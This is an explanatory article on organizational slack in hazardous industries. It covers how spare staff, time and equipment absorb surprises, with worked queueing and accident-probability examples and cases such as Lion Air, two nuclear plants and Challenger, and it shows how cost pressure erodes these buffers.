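# Organizational slack as a safety buffer, and how cost and time pressure erode it

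## What organizational slack is

Organizational slack is the staff, time, money, equipment and knowledge that an organization holds beyond the minimum it needs for normal output. Economists and management scholars developed the idea in the 1960s to explain how firms behave. Researchers studying hazardous industries later adopted it because spare resources help people handle events that nobody planned for.

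On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max left Denpasar, Bali, for Jakarta. Mechanics had just replaced a sensor, and the new one gave false readings that made a flight-control system repeatedly push the nose down. An off-duty pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit jumpseat. Two unnamed people familiar with the investigation told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that this pilot identified the problem and had the crew switch off the motor that was tilting the nose downward. The plane reached Jakarta. The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and no third pilot. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

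The comparison between the two flights is imperfect. The Jakarta Post's *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (2019) reports that the head of Indonesia's transport safety committee confirmed that a third pilot, qualified on the 737 Max, had been in the cockpit, but declined to describe that pilot's role. The first crew also knew about the new sensor, and FlightGlobal reported that investigators think this knowledge "may have helped". The second crew probably did not know what had happened on the previous flight. Their captain did seek help, sending for an engineer who was traveling on board between seven and eight minutes after takeoff, when less than four minutes of flight remained. If the unnamed sources are right, the first crew already had a qualified person in the cockpit, with no other job to do, when the trouble began.

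Hardly any of this was recorded at the time. The captain of the first flight logged three faults but left out the runaway nose-down trim and the switches that had stopped it, so the engineers in Jakarta worked from an incomplete account. The committee's first report on the crash, a month later, did not mention the third pilot. *On the Edge*, a study of how organizations deal with warnings, describes a general pattern of this kind. Accident investigations tend to give less weight to resources, which are further back in the chain of causes than a pilot's error or a broken part.

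### Three definitions

Richard Cyert and James March gave the classic definition of slack in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom stays only while the firm gives them enough. Slack is the difference between the resources the firm has and the "payments required to maintain the coalition", as quoted by the management scholar Osamu Suzuki. This definition is broad enough to include dividends higher than shareholders would have accepted and wages higher than needed to keep workers. In the Drucker Forum's *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, the sociologist Erhard Friedberg gives the more concrete example of unofficial stockpiles that build up around a factory and let each workshop keep working through a small supply problem until someone fixes it.

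In 1981 L. J. Bourgeois defined slack as a cushion of actual or potential resources that lets an organization adapt to internal or external pressure and start changes of its own. Potential resources are those the organization does not yet hold, such as money it could borrow. Later work, including another paper by Suzuki, divides slack into three categories: unabsorbed slack, such as cash in hand; absorbed slack, such as extra staff or overheads, which is already part of running costs and takes effort to free up; and potential slack.

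Bourgeois also complained that writers credited slack with many effects, from calming conflicts over goals to encouraging office politics, but rarely tried to measure it. He proposed a measure based on companies' financial accounts. This made large statistical studies possible, but accounts are a poor guide to safety because they can show that a company has plenty of cash but not whether anyone on the night shift has a free hour. The concept also remained vague. *Modeling Organizational Slack*, which tested a new model on the accounts of 30 computer firms, still called it "a fairly ambiguous construct".

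*Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996) gives the most useful definition of slack for safety, which is resources in excess of the minimum necessary to produce a given level of output. This minimum is a baseline, so the resources above it can in principle be counted. Idle staff and unused capacity qualify, though a generous dividend is harder to fit into the definition. Nohria and Gulati also found that both too little and too much slack may hurt innovation, which is the root of a long dispute.

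The minimum is hard to determine. In 2002 the operating rooms at St. John's Regional Health Center, a hospital in Missouri, were running at 100 percent of capacity. Emergencies made up about a fifth of the load, and each one bumped a long-scheduled surgery. Doctors waited hours to perform two-hour procedures and sometimes operated at 2 a.m. An outside adviser told the hospital to leave one room unused, according to strategy+business's *Cut Your Company's Fat but Keep Some Slack*. Someone planning from the surgery schedule would see that room as excess, but it is arguably part of the minimum if emergencies count as normal work. Many arguments about cutting slack depend on which of these views the person drawing up the budget holds.

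### The forms it takes

The empty operating room is slack in equipment. The jumpseat pilot was slack in staff, and a more routine example is having more workers than the current workload requires. Slack in time can be a formal allowance. In 1948, 3M decided to let employees spend 15 percent of their paid hours on side projects, and it credits that decision with the Post-it Note, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?*. In a hazardous plant, slack in time might be a spare day between the end of an inspection and the planned restart. Slack in money is a cash reserve or an unused credit line that lets a firm halt production for a week and still pay wages. Slack in knowledge, the least tangible kind, might be an operator who also knows a neighbor's job, or an analyst who has a different theory of why a pump keeps failing.

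An organization cannot quickly convert one form of slack into another. Even with enough money, recruiting and training an operator takes months, and no amount of money could have put a third pilot in the cockpit of the second Lion Air flight once it was in the air. An organization can therefore have plenty of one form of slack and too little of another, and the shortage limits what it can do in an emergency.

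It also matters how the slack got there. In *Removing Waste While Preserving Slack*, Tarcisio Saurin argues for looking well beyond the time buffers and inventories that factory managers usually count. Saurin's wider research also distinguishes slack that someone designed in from slack that happens to be available. The empty operating room was designed in, while the third Lion Air pilot was there by luck. Lucky slack costs nothing extra, but because nobody has it on a list, it can vanish without anyone deciding to remove it.

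Designed slack has the opposite weakness, since everyone can see it. *Making room for slack*, the outline of a conference session in which Saurin took part, warns that people will probably see a fixed buffer of extra resources as waste, and that there will be growing pressure to use it for other projects. Its alternative is a system that borrows people or equipment from elsewhere when needed. Such a system costs more to design but less to run, and it depends on the lender having people or equipment to spare that day.

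### High reliability organizations

Safety researchers encountered slack in their fieldwork. In the 1980s, a group at Berkeley around Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began to study organizations that ran hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, which they came to call high reliability organizations. *Organizing for Reliability* recounts that their first three sites were the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California.

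Such organizations work differently when they are busy. La Porte and Paula Consolini described in 1991 how air traffic controllers work by rank and routine in quiet hours. When traffic builds up, colleagues gather around the busiest controller and act as extra pairs of eyes, which is only possible if some of them are free to get up. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described five habits of these organizations. People worry about small failures, resist simple explanations, stay close to day-to-day operations, build up the ability to recover, and let whoever knows the problem best make the decisions. A summary by Psych Safety, an online guide to the field, connects the resistance to simple explanations with "conceptual slack", meaning that people maintain several divergent views of the same system.

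Slack is expensive to maintain. In the foreword to Le Coze and Journé's *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024), Eric Marsden writes that the high reliability scholars saw the value of keeping some slack "even at the expense of everyday efficiency". The organizations they studied could afford it because they had unusual backing. Paul Schulman (2021), one of those scholars, points out that the public dreads reactor accidents and midair collisions so much that governments and regulators provide stable funding and political support to prevent them. An ordinary company, where production and safety compete for the same budget, has no such support.

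The group chose its sites for their good records, which weakens the research as evidence. Without comparable studies of similar organizations that failed, nobody can say how much of the safety came from slack and how much from strict regulation, long experience or well-understood machinery.

### Schulman's nuclear plant

Schulman's best-known contribution is a 1993 study of the Diablo Canyon plant. For six months from the fall of 1989, the research team had nearly complete access to the plant, watching operations at all hours and interviewing people from control room operators to senior managers. Schulman begins the article with a concern about the erosion of slack. When performance margins narrow, managers are tempted to "lock in" good performance with more detailed rules, formal lines of authority and sharply separated jobs. Schulman came to the opposite view, concluding that the plant's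 reliability came from managing constant fluctuation in how departments worked together, which preserved the protective functions of slack.

This requires a broader idea of slack than spare people and equipment. Schulman adds control slack, which is individuals' freedom to act without an order or procedure dictating what they do, and conceptual slack, which is disagreement within the organization about how its own technology works. Neither appears in a budget, and a plant could keep every employee yet lose both by writing tighter job descriptions and discouraging argument.

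The later essay gives practical examples. An operator who says "we're operating outside of analysis" can trigger a reactor shutdown without anyone first having to prove that something has broken. Planning sessions include questions such as what staff are assuming and what happens if they are wrong. After a session to revise a procedure, one maintenance manager cautioned supervisors against letting their crews believe "we've thought of everything". Schulman also lists the loss of cooperation and trust between departments among the warning signs that such organizations watch for, along with physical signs such as excessive temperature or missing backup equipment.

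The freedom to shut a reactor down is itself a strong rule, so the 1993 study should not be read as a case against rules. Jean-Christophe Le Coze, in the opening chapter of *Compliance and Initiative*, finds it hard to imagine nuclear power or civil aviation becoming as safe as they are now without procedures that people follow, though workers still need room for judgment where a procedure does not fit. Schulman's evidence also comes from a single plant with a good record. It shows that a well-run organization can keep this sort of freedom and stay safe, but not how a badly run one would use it.

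### Tight coupling

How much slack a system needs depends partly on how fast trouble spreads through it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used the term tight coupling for systems in which one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is little time to intervene. A chemical reactor is tightly coupled, while a university is loosely coupled because a canceled lecture can wait until next week. Perrow noted that people in loosely coupled systems can usually improvise a buffer or a substitute, but designers of tightly coupled systems have to build them in beforehand.

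The second Lion Air flight was tightly coupled in this sense. In its last six and a half minutes, the system moved the nose down more than twenty times, often within seconds of a pilot's correction, while the first officer was reading a checklist and answering the radio. Friedberg's factory stockpiles, by contrast, loosen the coupling between workshops, so a late delivery to one does not immediately stop the next.

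Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and too complex for their operators to follow. The high reliability researchers were more hopeful about preventing them. Both agree that slack is hardest to add where the system moves fastest.

### Redundancy, safety margin and waste

Redundancy is a second person, part or check that can do the job if the first fails. It often overlaps with slack, but it has an assigned task and guards against a failure that someone foresaw. The copilot of an airliner is redundancy and belongs to the minimum crew, so an airline with two pilots in every cockpit has no slack there. The third pilot was slack, free to do whatever the situation required. The 737 Max lacked redundancy at a critical point, because the system that pushed the nose down took its reading from a single sensor.

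A safety margin is the distance between how a system is running and the point at which it fails. For an aircraft, part of that distance is height above the ground. Slack consists of the resources people use to restore that margin when it starts to shrink. An organization can have one without the other. A plant running well inside its limits with an exhausted skeleton crew has margin but no slack, and it may stay safe until something drifts. *On the Edge* notes that even ample resources do not guarantee that an organization will apply them to the right problem.

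Waste is harder to distinguish from slack, because the two look the same when nothing is going wrong. A spare part that fits no machine in the building is waste, but one for a pump that has not failed in six years could be either, depending on what one expects to need. According to Saurin, lean management, which tries to remove every activity and stock that adds no value, has no solid theory of the difference. Saurin warns that cutting waste can use up the slack people need when conditions change. Lean does handle time and inventories with some care, but those categories leave out resources such as a foreman's knowledge of which supplier will deliver on a Sunday.

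## How spare capacity absorbs surprises

When something unexpected happens, slack helps in four ways. Someone notices the problem, someone is free to investigate it, other work can wait in the meantime, and a second person can correct the first one's misunderstanding. Each of these depends on different resources, so a shortage in one can make the others ineffective.

A building's layout can reduce the attention staff need to notice problems. At a leading private hospital in Brazil during the Covid-19 pandemic, intensive care staff could see into patients' rooms from the nursing station, so they did not have to go in as often. In *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units*, Marczyk, Saurin and colleagues (2023) counted this as a form of slack.

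Investigating a problem requires someone who can leave their current work. *The Role of Slack in Standardized Work in Construction* (Fireman, Saurin and Formoso, 2018) describes how, in some Toyota plants, a worker who has trouble installing seats calls one designated helper. That helper also has a designated helper, and the chain reaches the plant manager in three to five links. If everyone in the chain is fully occupied, no one can answer the call.

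Whether other work can wait depends on the organization's goals as well as its equipment. The high reliability researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert flights without serious consequences. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes this freedom as essential slack and points out that a carrier at war has less of it.

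A second view can fail to help even when enough people are present. At one nuclear plant described in *On the Edge*, new instruments took over a task that operators had done by hand. When a problem developed, some of those present detected it, but the people in charge did not acknowledge it. The newer staff were less experienced and less assertive than their predecessors, and the plant lacked the habit of arguing that Schulman called conceptual slack.

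### How long a problem waits

How soon someone can look at a problem depends on how busy people already are. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a formula for the simplest case, in which one worker handles jobs one at a time:

mean wait = service time × utilization / (1 − utilization)

Service time is the average length of a job, and utilization is the share of the worker's capacity in use. The table shows what happens when jobs take one hour on average.

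| Utilization | Mean wait before work starts | Chance of waiting more than 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 0.3% |
| 80% | 4 hours | 11% |
| 90% | 9 hours | 33% |
| 95% | 19 hours | 58% |
| 99% | 99 hours | 90% |

At 80 percent utilization, the worker has no jobs 20 percent of the time, one job 16 percent of the time, and two jobs 12.8 percent of the time, with each higher number 0.8 times as likely as the one before. The average is four jobs. A new arrival has to wait for all of them, which takes about four hours if each job takes about an hour. MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* warns students not to confuse this wait with the total time until a job is finished, which includes the job itself and is five hours here.

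The total time doubles whenever the spare capacity halves. It is five hours with 20 percent of capacity free, 10 hours with 10 percent free and 20 hours with 5 percent free. The curve keeps getting steeper as utilization rises, with no special point at around 80 percent, where Psych Safety's *Queueing Theory & Slack* places the turning point. At 100 percent, the formula gives no finite answer because the line keeps growing. St. John's hospital was running its operating rooms at that level, and its surgeons supplied extra capacity by working at night.

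The same steepness means that a small increase in speed can bring a huge improvement when a system is almost full, according to lecture notes from the University of Bristol. In the one-hour example, a worker at 95 percent utilization who becomes about 6 percent faster cuts the average wait from 19 hours to between eight and nine.

*M/M/1 Model*, a teaching note from the National University of Singapore, lists the strong assumptions behind these numbers. Jobs arrive at random and independently of one another, their lengths vary widely around the average (following an exponential distribution), one worker handles them all, the line can grow to any length, and the supply of possible jobs never runs out. The formula also gives a long-run average, so it applies only when jobs arrive more slowly than the worker can do them.

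The wait depends heavily on how much arrivals and job times vary. Virtamo's *The M/G/1/ queue* shows that the wait is half as long if every job takes the same time. Kingman's formula, a more general approximation, multiplies the wait by a measure of this variation. When arrivals and job times are perfectly regular, the measure is zero and nobody waits, even at very high utilization. This is why an assembly line can run with little spare capacity and an emergency room cannot. Psych Safety makes the same point and adds that the real danger is believing an environment is stable when it isn't.

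People also differ from the servers in the formula because they can shorten the queue by skipping steps when under pressure. The shortage then reduces the safety margin without creating a backlog. Fireman and colleagues describe workarounds that harm both safety and quality on building sites, where drawings, materials or equipment are often missing when a task is due to start.

### Work that can be dropped

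Psych Safety argues that people can use spare time for learning or experiments instead of sitting idle, as long as they can interrupt those activities. Its example is Google's "20 percent time" for side projects.

The mathematics supports this. Suppose a worker is busy 95 percent of the time with one-hour jobs, and emergencies take up a fifth of the worker's capacity, roughly their share of the load at St. John's. If the worker handles everything in order of arrival, an emergency waits 19 hours on average. If the worker drops ordinary jobs the moment an emergency comes in, the average wait falls to 15 minutes. If the worker must finish the current job first, as a surgeon would, the average is about 71 minutes.

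When emergencies can interrupt ordinary jobs, those jobs take 25 hours on average from arrival to completion, up from 20. That is a good trade-off if the ordinary work is tidying up procedures, but a poor one if it is preventive maintenance that will become urgent after enough delays.

### Recovering from a surge

The queue formula covers everyday randomness, but a surge, when a lot of extra work arrives at once, needs a different calculation. Suppose a team that can do 10 jobs a day suddenly receives 20 extra. If its normal load is 8 jobs a day, it can use the spare capacity of 2 jobs a day to clear the backlog in 10 days. If its normal load is 9.5, it can clear only half a job of the backlog a day, so recovery takes 40 days. The busier team does about 19 percent more work in normal times but takes four times as long to recover.

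The longer recovery makes a second surge more dangerous. If 20 extra jobs arrived every 30 days, the first team would be back to normal for most of each month. The busier team would have five jobs left when the next batch came and 10 when the following one did, and would never catch up.

This calculation leaves out overtime, outside help and the errors that tired people make. It also treats every job as if it can wait. With a leaking valve or a deteriorating patient, the harm may occur long before day 10, so the useful slack is whatever lets someone take that job first.

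Toyota, whose production system inspired lean management, plans for small surges of this kind. Fireman and colleagues cite accounts of its assembly lines running two eight-hour shifts with a four-hour gap between them, so a shift that misses its quota has time to catch up. They also cite lean manuals that recommend planning each step to take 80 percent of the time customer demand allows, so that slow workers or machine trouble do not hold up the line.

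### Two nuclear plants after budget cuts

*On the Edge* (1999), by Alfred Marcus and Mary Nichols of the University of Minnesota, examined how people behave when slack disappears, which formulas cannot show. Marcus and Nichols compared two American nuclear facilities of about the same age and with the same reactor technology, using the pseudonyms Medallion Juncture and Peninsula Haven. Industry experts considered Medallion Juncture world class in the 1980s, while Peninsula Haven was one of the most troubled facilities in the country. Marcus and Nichols interviewed 24 members of the two management teams in 1992 and 1994, collected documents, and had people at each site review the written case histories.

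Medallion Juncture had used its resources to prevent problems. Staff examined every major component every five years and gave extra maintenance to equipment they distrusted, even when the vendor assured them it was unnecessary. Before a planned shutdown, they fixed as many small leaks and faults as they could, to leave less work for when the reactor was off. More than 40 people worked in training. At Peninsula Haven, people dealt with tasks as they arose and planned month by month. New managers and consultants kept arriving with new programs, few of which anyone carried through.

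Both owners then demanded lower costs. Managers at Medallion Juncture had to cut the budget by as much as 4 percent, working backward from a fixed total to decide what to give up. Peninsula Haven cut the number of senior reactor operators, gave them less time for retraining and downgraded the job of planning shutdowns.

Medallion Juncture began to resemble its weaker counterpart. Engineers had more to do and were unsure whether they could stay as watchful as before. During one shutdown, scheduled to be among the shortest in the plant's history, staff had to make unexpected decisions on the spot despite careful planning. The federal regulator sent a special investigation team, mainly because someone had acted without a second check. Management responded with closer supervision, more paperwork and stricter compliance with procedures, the reaction to shrinking margins that Schulman had worried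 about at Diablo Canyon.

At Peninsula Haven, the cuts reinforced old habits. The preventive maintenance program lost funding and priority. During one shutdown, an operator made an error that earlier studies had identified as possible, important backup systems did not work, and a reactor suffered severe equipment damage. Staff had promised to fix these problems but had not done so.

Marcus and Nichols conclude that slack lets an organization anticipate trouble, for example by paying for staff to track and analyze small problems. Without slack, people can still recover, but they mostly react after the fact. Neither plant had a serious accident, so the study is about how organizations drift toward danger. It also cannot isolate the effect of money, because both plants were aging and experienced workers were leaving Medallion Juncture. The findings depend on what managers remembered and chose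 to say, and the two plants were extremes, picked for their contrasting reputations.

Broader statistics weakly support the same conclusion. *On the Edge* summarizes an earlier analysis of 74 nuclear plants from 1980 to 1985, which found that low returns on a utility's assets preceded more "significant events", such as the degradation of important safety equipment. The analysis had many variables and few plants, and low profits are only a rough sign of low slack. Utilities did tend to spend more after trouble had begun. In the second half of the 1980s, plants on the regulator's watch list raised their spending on operations and maintenance by 77 percent, compared with 36 percent at other plants.

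### Matching slack to the problem

Spare pumps are little help to a plant whose engineers are overloaded. Saurin and Werle (2017), in *A framework for the analysis of slack in socio-technical systems*, propose an eleven-step method for finding such mismatches. Analysts gather evidence on where work varies unpredictably and what slack exists, including arrangements staff have made themselves. They describe all forms of slack on a common scale, then rank the sources of variability by how well slack covers them, so managers can see which need attention first. Saurin and Werle tried the method in a hospital maternity ward.

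One framework divides slack into five strategies. Two of them, redundancy and control slack, also appear in the work of Schulman and the high reliability researchers. The third, work in progress, means stocks of materials and partly finished goods. The fourth, margins of maneuver, comes from rearranging what the organization already has, for instance by moving workers with several skills to wherever they are needed. The fifth, cognitive diversity, is close to Schulman's conceptual slack.

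Fireman and colleagues applied the five strategies to building sites, where a crew needs eight things before it can start a task, including a finished design, materials, workers, equipment and enough space. They charted which strategies could deal with a shortfall in each. Stocks, the best-known kind of slack in construction, covered only two of the eight. Cognitive diversity also covered two, the design and the workers' performance. Redundancy and margins of maneuver covered far more. They also noticed that strategies can conflict, because too many repeat inspections take away the freedom that control slack is meant to provide.

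The grid is based on the researchers' judgment about what could help, and nobody has shown that sites with better coverage have fewer accidents. The grid is useful for finding gaps, such as a site that has plenty of bricks but nobody who can cover for an absent crane operator.

The Brazilian hospital combined several strategies. When Covid patients threatened to fill its intensive care units, it suspended elective surgery. This freed a surgical ward for bone marrow transplant patients, and the hospital turned their old ward into an intensive care unit with 22 beds. During the worst peak, in March and April 2021, it also turned the surgical recovery room into an intensive care unit, with 30 beds and at least 30 staff on every shift. However, Marczyk and colleagues found several signs that the converted units had worse infrastructure than purpose-built ones.

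They measured slack as whatever exceeded the legal minimum, so their results depended on how that minimum was defined. A patient room of 19 square meters had 90 percent slack against a Brazilian minimum of 10, but would have less than 6 percent against the American minimum of 18 that they cite.

### When a backup adds risk

The most serious criticism of slack is that redundancy can itself cause accidents. Perrow argued that backup parts make a system more complex and harder to understand, and gave many examples of safety devices that had caused accidents. Backups can also make people careless. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, managers knew that the joints in its booster rockets had a second rubber seal, or O-ring, behind the first. Leveson and colleagues write that this backup made the managers overconfident about launching in cold weather. When the first seal failed,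 it caused the second to fail too.

Leveson's group largely agrees with Perrow about redundancy but limits the argument to certain systems. In their view, duplicates work well against random breakdowns in loosely coupled systems but do nothing about a design flaw. The Mars Polar Lander was lost after its software registered normal signals from the unfolding landing legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. Every component had performed as specified, and a spare copy of the software would have produced the same error. The group prefers to remove the hazard, simplify the system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control, for example, keeps planes far enough apart for controllers to correct an error before it causes harm.

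Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) extended the criticism to people, warning that adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could make the sites less secure. One error or one traitor might defeat the whole force, guards might leave the work to their colleagues, and managers who felt protected might take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer model to simulate a growing guard force, and the results supported two of these three hypotheses.

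The size of the effect depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at about 84 percent, and is useless with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reran the model so that each new guard reduced colleagues' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly. With a 5 percent reduction, the force's effectiveness rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there well past 15 guards.

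Bunn also says that a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task, much as NASA had people double-check shuttle work, and that its guards are less likely to run away from a fight if they expect to win. However, Bunn warns that a site can add guards badly, by making the existing ones work longer hours or by rushing background checks and training. Bunn proposes measuring performance in exercises with mock attackers, which American nuclear sites already hold.

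Duplicates that share a weakness therefore make poor slack. Time to stop and think is more reliable, and so is a person with different information or a different theory, because neither relies on duplicates of the same part. Freedom to act locally is safest where the action leads to a state that is safe for everyone else too. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing, which is almost always safe because there is little other traffic. Leveson and colleagues note that at a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway.

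### Problems that buffers hide

Advocates of lean production object to buffers for a different reason. If a pile of parts sits between two machines, the second can keep running when the first breaks down, so nobody is in a hurry to find out why it broke. Without the pile, the line stops and people look into the fault. Marczyk and colleagues give the example of a hospital ward that used two automated cabinets to dispense medicines because demand was uneven during the day. After staff spread the demand more evenly, the ward needed only one.

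This objection fits the mathematics. Irregular work makes lines grow, so removing the irregularity shortens the wait without any spare capacity. Where managers can do that, it is often better than adding a buffer. But they cannot schedule epidemics, storms or undiscovered faults, and there Saurin's warning about cutting waste still applies. Toyota's own help chain suggests a compromise, because a call down the chain absorbs the problem and also alerts a second person to it, which a stockpile does not do. Other organizations could get a similar benefit by recording each use of a buffer and asking why it was needed.

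### Too much slack

The third objection is that people with plenty of resources become lazy. It usually rests on Nohria and Gulati's survey of 264 departments in two multinational companies, which found an inverted U between slack and innovation. They argue that slack encourages people to experiment but weakens discipline over the experiments. In a later article (1997), they blame complacency and lax controls for the downward half of the curve.

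The survey measured new ideas, not accidents, so the amount of slack that produces the most innovation in a company department may be far too little for a reactor crew, or more than it needs. Reactor crews could still become complacent if they trust extra safeguards too much. The best protection is probably to give spare staff real work that they can drop at once. Medallion Juncture did something like this in its good years, when staff used the time before a shutdown to fix small leaks.

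## Why safety margins lose budget contests

Managers have to divide a fixed budget among competing uses, and they usually have much better evidence for spending on output than for spending on safety. Those who cut slack rarely intend to make anything more dangerous.

### Production and protection

Every organization that runs hazardous technology divides its money, equipment, people and time between producing output and preventing harm. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) argued that these two goals, which he later called production and protection, are compatible in the long run. In the short run they compete, and Reason thought decision makers would tend to favor production.

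One reason is that spending on output has fairly certain results, while the results of safety spending are much less certain. Chance plays such a large part in accidents that a plant can have a bad year after improving its maintenance or a good one after neglecting it. Production figures also arrive quickly, are easy to read and are rewarding for the people who achieved them, while news about safety is mostly bad, irregular and often misleading. Managers may find safety news compelling only after a major accident or a string of smaller ones.

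Even managers who follow this news can misread it. They may blame a poor record on careless operators, or reassure themselves by listing the safety devices already in place. Reason considers both reactions understandable, but they keep managers from finding out what is wrong.

The effects of a bad decision can also appear far from the meeting where managers made it, as an understaffed shift, a badly trained operator or a shoddy repair. Reason calls these latent failures because they can lie dormant for years until they combine with something else, such as an operator's slip. In an industry analysis of 180 event reports from nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, operators had initiated only about 8 percent of the root causes, by Reason's reckoning. Most lay in maintenance or in managers' decisions.

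Formal risk assessments may also miss the change. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers tend to use failure rates that assume proper maintenance, while their risk models give little weight to the maintenance itself. A plant could therefore halve its maintenance crew without changing its calculated risk.

### Three boundaries

Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, wanted to explain why many small decisions so often add up in the same direction. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured an organization's work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries.

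An organization operates within three boundaries. The first is economic failure, beyond which the organization cannot cover its costs. Managers avoid it by asking for more output from fewer resources. The second is unacceptable workload, beyond which people cannot or will not do the job. Workers avoid it by finding easier methods. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which people lose control of the process and an accident may follow.

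Inside this space, people constantly vary how they work. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random motion of gas molecules. On their own, they would not move the work in any particular direction. But managers reward variations that save money, and workers keep the ones that save effort. Both pressures push the work toward the third boundary. People get little warning as they approach it, unlike the other two.

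Suppose a night crew has to test a backup pump every week. After a hiring freeze leaves the crew one person short, it starts testing every two weeks. Nothing happens, because the main pump is working. Rasmussen argued that systems with several layers of protection are prone to this kind of decay, since weakening one layer has no immediate, visible effect. The risk of testing less often also depends on what other people have done, and is much greater if the day shift has been postponing repairs to the main pump.

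The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Rasmussen traced the conditions for the accident to decisions in separate parts of the business. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers reduced the ship's stability. Managers had put the crew under time pressure and transferred the ship to a port where a different berth changed the docking procedure. Reason describes the crew as overworked and undermanned. People in each department were trying to control their own costs, and none of them could easily see the combined effect.

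Rasmussen concluded that if someone had removed the immediate cause of such an accident, another would very likely have triggered it later. This claim is hard to test because nobody can rerun a ferry company's history. The model is also a diagram without units, so it shows which way work is likely to move, but not how fast or how much margin is left.

A later version, in *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), adds a fourth line called the marginal boundary. An organization sets this line for itself, some distance short of where it thinks accidents begin. A hospital might decide never to start an operation without a free intensive care bed. Crossing the line without harm is a near miss. But only an accident shows unambiguously where the real boundary lies. After a painful and well-publicized accident, organizations usually move their own line inward in one step, but it creeps outward again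 during long quiet periods.

Cook and Rasmussen's main example is an American hospital that had run out of empty beds. Patient A could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. Patient B was in the recovery room, waiting for an intensive care bed. Patient C was in that bed and well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but patient D had the ward bed and was waiting for a relative to drive him home, which held up surgery. The hospital remained in this state for about five weeks. Cook and Rasmussen blame modern management for removing the buffers that used to absorb surges, and add that the financial payoff can be high because the hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients. The accounts show that gain every month but may never show the added danger.

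### What accident-free years can prove

Suppose a plant has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year. Managers make a cut that either has no effect on this risk or doubles it to 2 percent, and they think the two possibilities are equally likely. The table shows how much they learn from a record with no serious accidents.

| Years without an accident | Chance of this record at 1% annual risk | Chance at 2% annual risk | Probability that the cut doubled the risk |
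|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 49% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 47% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 38% |

If a dangerous cut lowers the chance of five years without an accident only from 95 to 90 percent, then five such years should barely change anyone's mind about whether the cut was safe. A manager who started at even odds would need about 68 years without an accident, far longer than most managers stay in a job, to think the cut was twice as likely to be safe as dangerous.

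Cutting a safety margin can look like a saving for years even when it loses money on average. Suppose a cut saves $1 million a year and a serious accident would cost $200 million. If the cut raises the annual risk of an accident by one percentage point, it adds an average of $2 million a year in accident costs, twice what it saves. Yet there is a 90 percent chance that after five years the manager who made the cut can report $5 million in savings and no accidents.

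Pooling records across plants makes a doubling of risk easier to detect, but the evidence is still not conclusive. A group of 100 similar plants would expect about five accidents in five years at the lower risk and 10 at the higher. If the group treated eight or more accidents as proof of the higher risk, it would raise a false alarm about 13 percent of the time and miss a real doubling about 22 percent of the time.

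Near misses are another source of evidence. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, recommends collecting them where accidents are rare, along with regular checks on the system's condition. A plant with 100 near misses for every accident could learn as much from its own records in five years as the group of 100 plants learns from accidents. This works only if the cut raises near misses and accidents in the same proportion, and if staff keep reporting near misses. Reporting takes time, and a crew has less of it after job cuts.

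Without such data, people tend to treat an absence of bad news as good news. Reason uses Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event". Safe operation takes constant effort, but people see only that nothing went wrong, so they assume that nothing will if they carry on as before.

### How a cut becomes the new baseline

When a cut appears to have succeeded, the reduced level becomes the starting point for the next budget. Suppose an organization makes one cut a year for six years, and each cut raises the annual accident risk by a quarter. The risk climbs from 1 percent to 3.8 percent, but the organization still has an 87 percent chance of getting through all six years without an accident. Anyone who compares each year only with the one before will see modest increases and miss that the risk has nearly quadrupled overall.

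The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process at NASA and named it the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from their own standards because they have repeated it without disaster. On shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the O-rings. They made repairs, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

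In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why this seemed reasonable at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again, while others became so common that they looked like normal operation. Following the rules also convinced people that they had done everything possible for safety. Vaughan found the same pattern in the years before NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

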